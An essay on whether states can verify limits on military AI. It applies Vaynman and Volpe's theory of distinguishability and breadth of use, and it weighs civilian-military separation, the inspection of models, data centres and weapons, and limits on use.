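If rival states could verify each other's limits on military AI, they would have less reason to fear falling behind. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask why states agree to limit some technologies and not others. Nearly every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain the difference. They look at how easily an observer can tell the two uses apart and how widely each sector uses the technology.

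Military and civilian versions of a technology are easier to tell apart if they look different, come from different production processes, appear in different places and take a long time to convert. For example, a battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks. If the versions are hard to tell apart, a state needs closer inspection to catch cheating.

When a technology is widely used, inspection is more dangerous for the state that allows it. Inspectors who enter an aircraft factory to count one type of plane may learn about many others. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn much less about the rest of a country's armed forces, because nuclear technology has few uses and is usually separate from other equipment.

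| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone", and their main example is anti-satellite weapons. By the late 1970s many ordinary spacecraft could also have attacked a satellite, so a ban would have needed inspections. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems, and the talks failed.

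They tested the theory on 24 military technologies, and the pattern of agreements mostly fitted it. But the classifications are judgements, and the theory assumes that everything else is equal. States might also have refused to limit drones simply because drones were so useful.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall into the dead zone, because its purpose is hard to see from outside and both sectors will use it for almost everything.

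### Does a civilian label make AI easier to check?

Institutional separation could move AI some way out of the dead zone, because military and civilian models would come from different training programmes and run in different places. But their weights would still look like any other computer files, and someone could copy a civilian model in hours and fine-tune it for military use between two inspections.

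The greater benefit would come from keeping military secrets out of civilian buildings. A state might let foreign inspectors into a data centre if they couldn't learn about its missiles there. But they would then be inspecting the place where the state has the least to hide, and they could still steal commercial secrets.

Suppose 10 of a hypothetical country's 100 civilian laboratories secretly work for the army. If all 100 can call themselves civilian, other states learn nothing from the label, and each laboratory still has a 10% chance of being a front. If inspectors expose 8 of the 10, only 2 of the remaining 92 are fronts, or about 2%. Other states then have more reason to trust the label, as long as the army can't copy a finished model.

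Rewarding a civilian label would also encourage cheating. India had reason to list more reactors as civilian because civilian reactors could use imported fuel. If the United States sold its best chips only to Chinese laboratories without military ties, China would have a similar reason to hide those ties, as the Soviet Union did with Biopreparat.

Inspection is easier when the inspectors come from the state's own legislature or courts, because a government worries much less about showing a classified model to its own cleared officials than to a rival's spies. Separation could therefore help domestic overseers find the people responsible for military AI, even if it did nothing to reassure Beijing or Washington. China's legislature and courts could hardly do the same, since the party controls them.

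### Models, data centres and weapons

Dasdan claims that military and civilian AI are inseparable and that verification is impossible. Both claims are largely right about base models. The same weights can answer a student's question or help plan an air raid, and an inspector can't tell by examining them which they will be used for.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with a nuclear treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers are developing ways to read a network's internal workings, but these don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

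A model fine-tuned on classified data is easier to distinguish from a commercial one. Inspectors who could test it might find that it recognises American radar signals, which a commercial model doesn't need to do. The obstacle in this case is political, because no army would let a rival's inspectors test such a model.

Data centres are easier to separate. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supplies, and states could in principle count the chips inside. A treaty could even cap a country's total computing regardless of its purpose. But outsiders can't easily tell what a particular chip is doing, and an army can rent civilian chips when it needs more. The claim that military and commercial AI can't be separated is therefore wrong about the buildings but mostly right about the work done inside them.

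The claim is weakest for deployed weapons. A missile launcher is plainly not a civilian product, and states have counted aircraft and armoured vehicles under treaties. Small drones are harder to classify, since many military ones look like civilian ones. Autonomy is even harder to detect, because a drone that waits for a human order to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update may turn one into the other.

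Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what they do with technology that has both military and commercial uses, rather than what they own. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not require either country to separate its AI institutions or admit inspectors. With limits on use, however, other states may learn of a violation only after the damage is done, which might be tolerable for a minor cyberattack but not for a nuclear launch.
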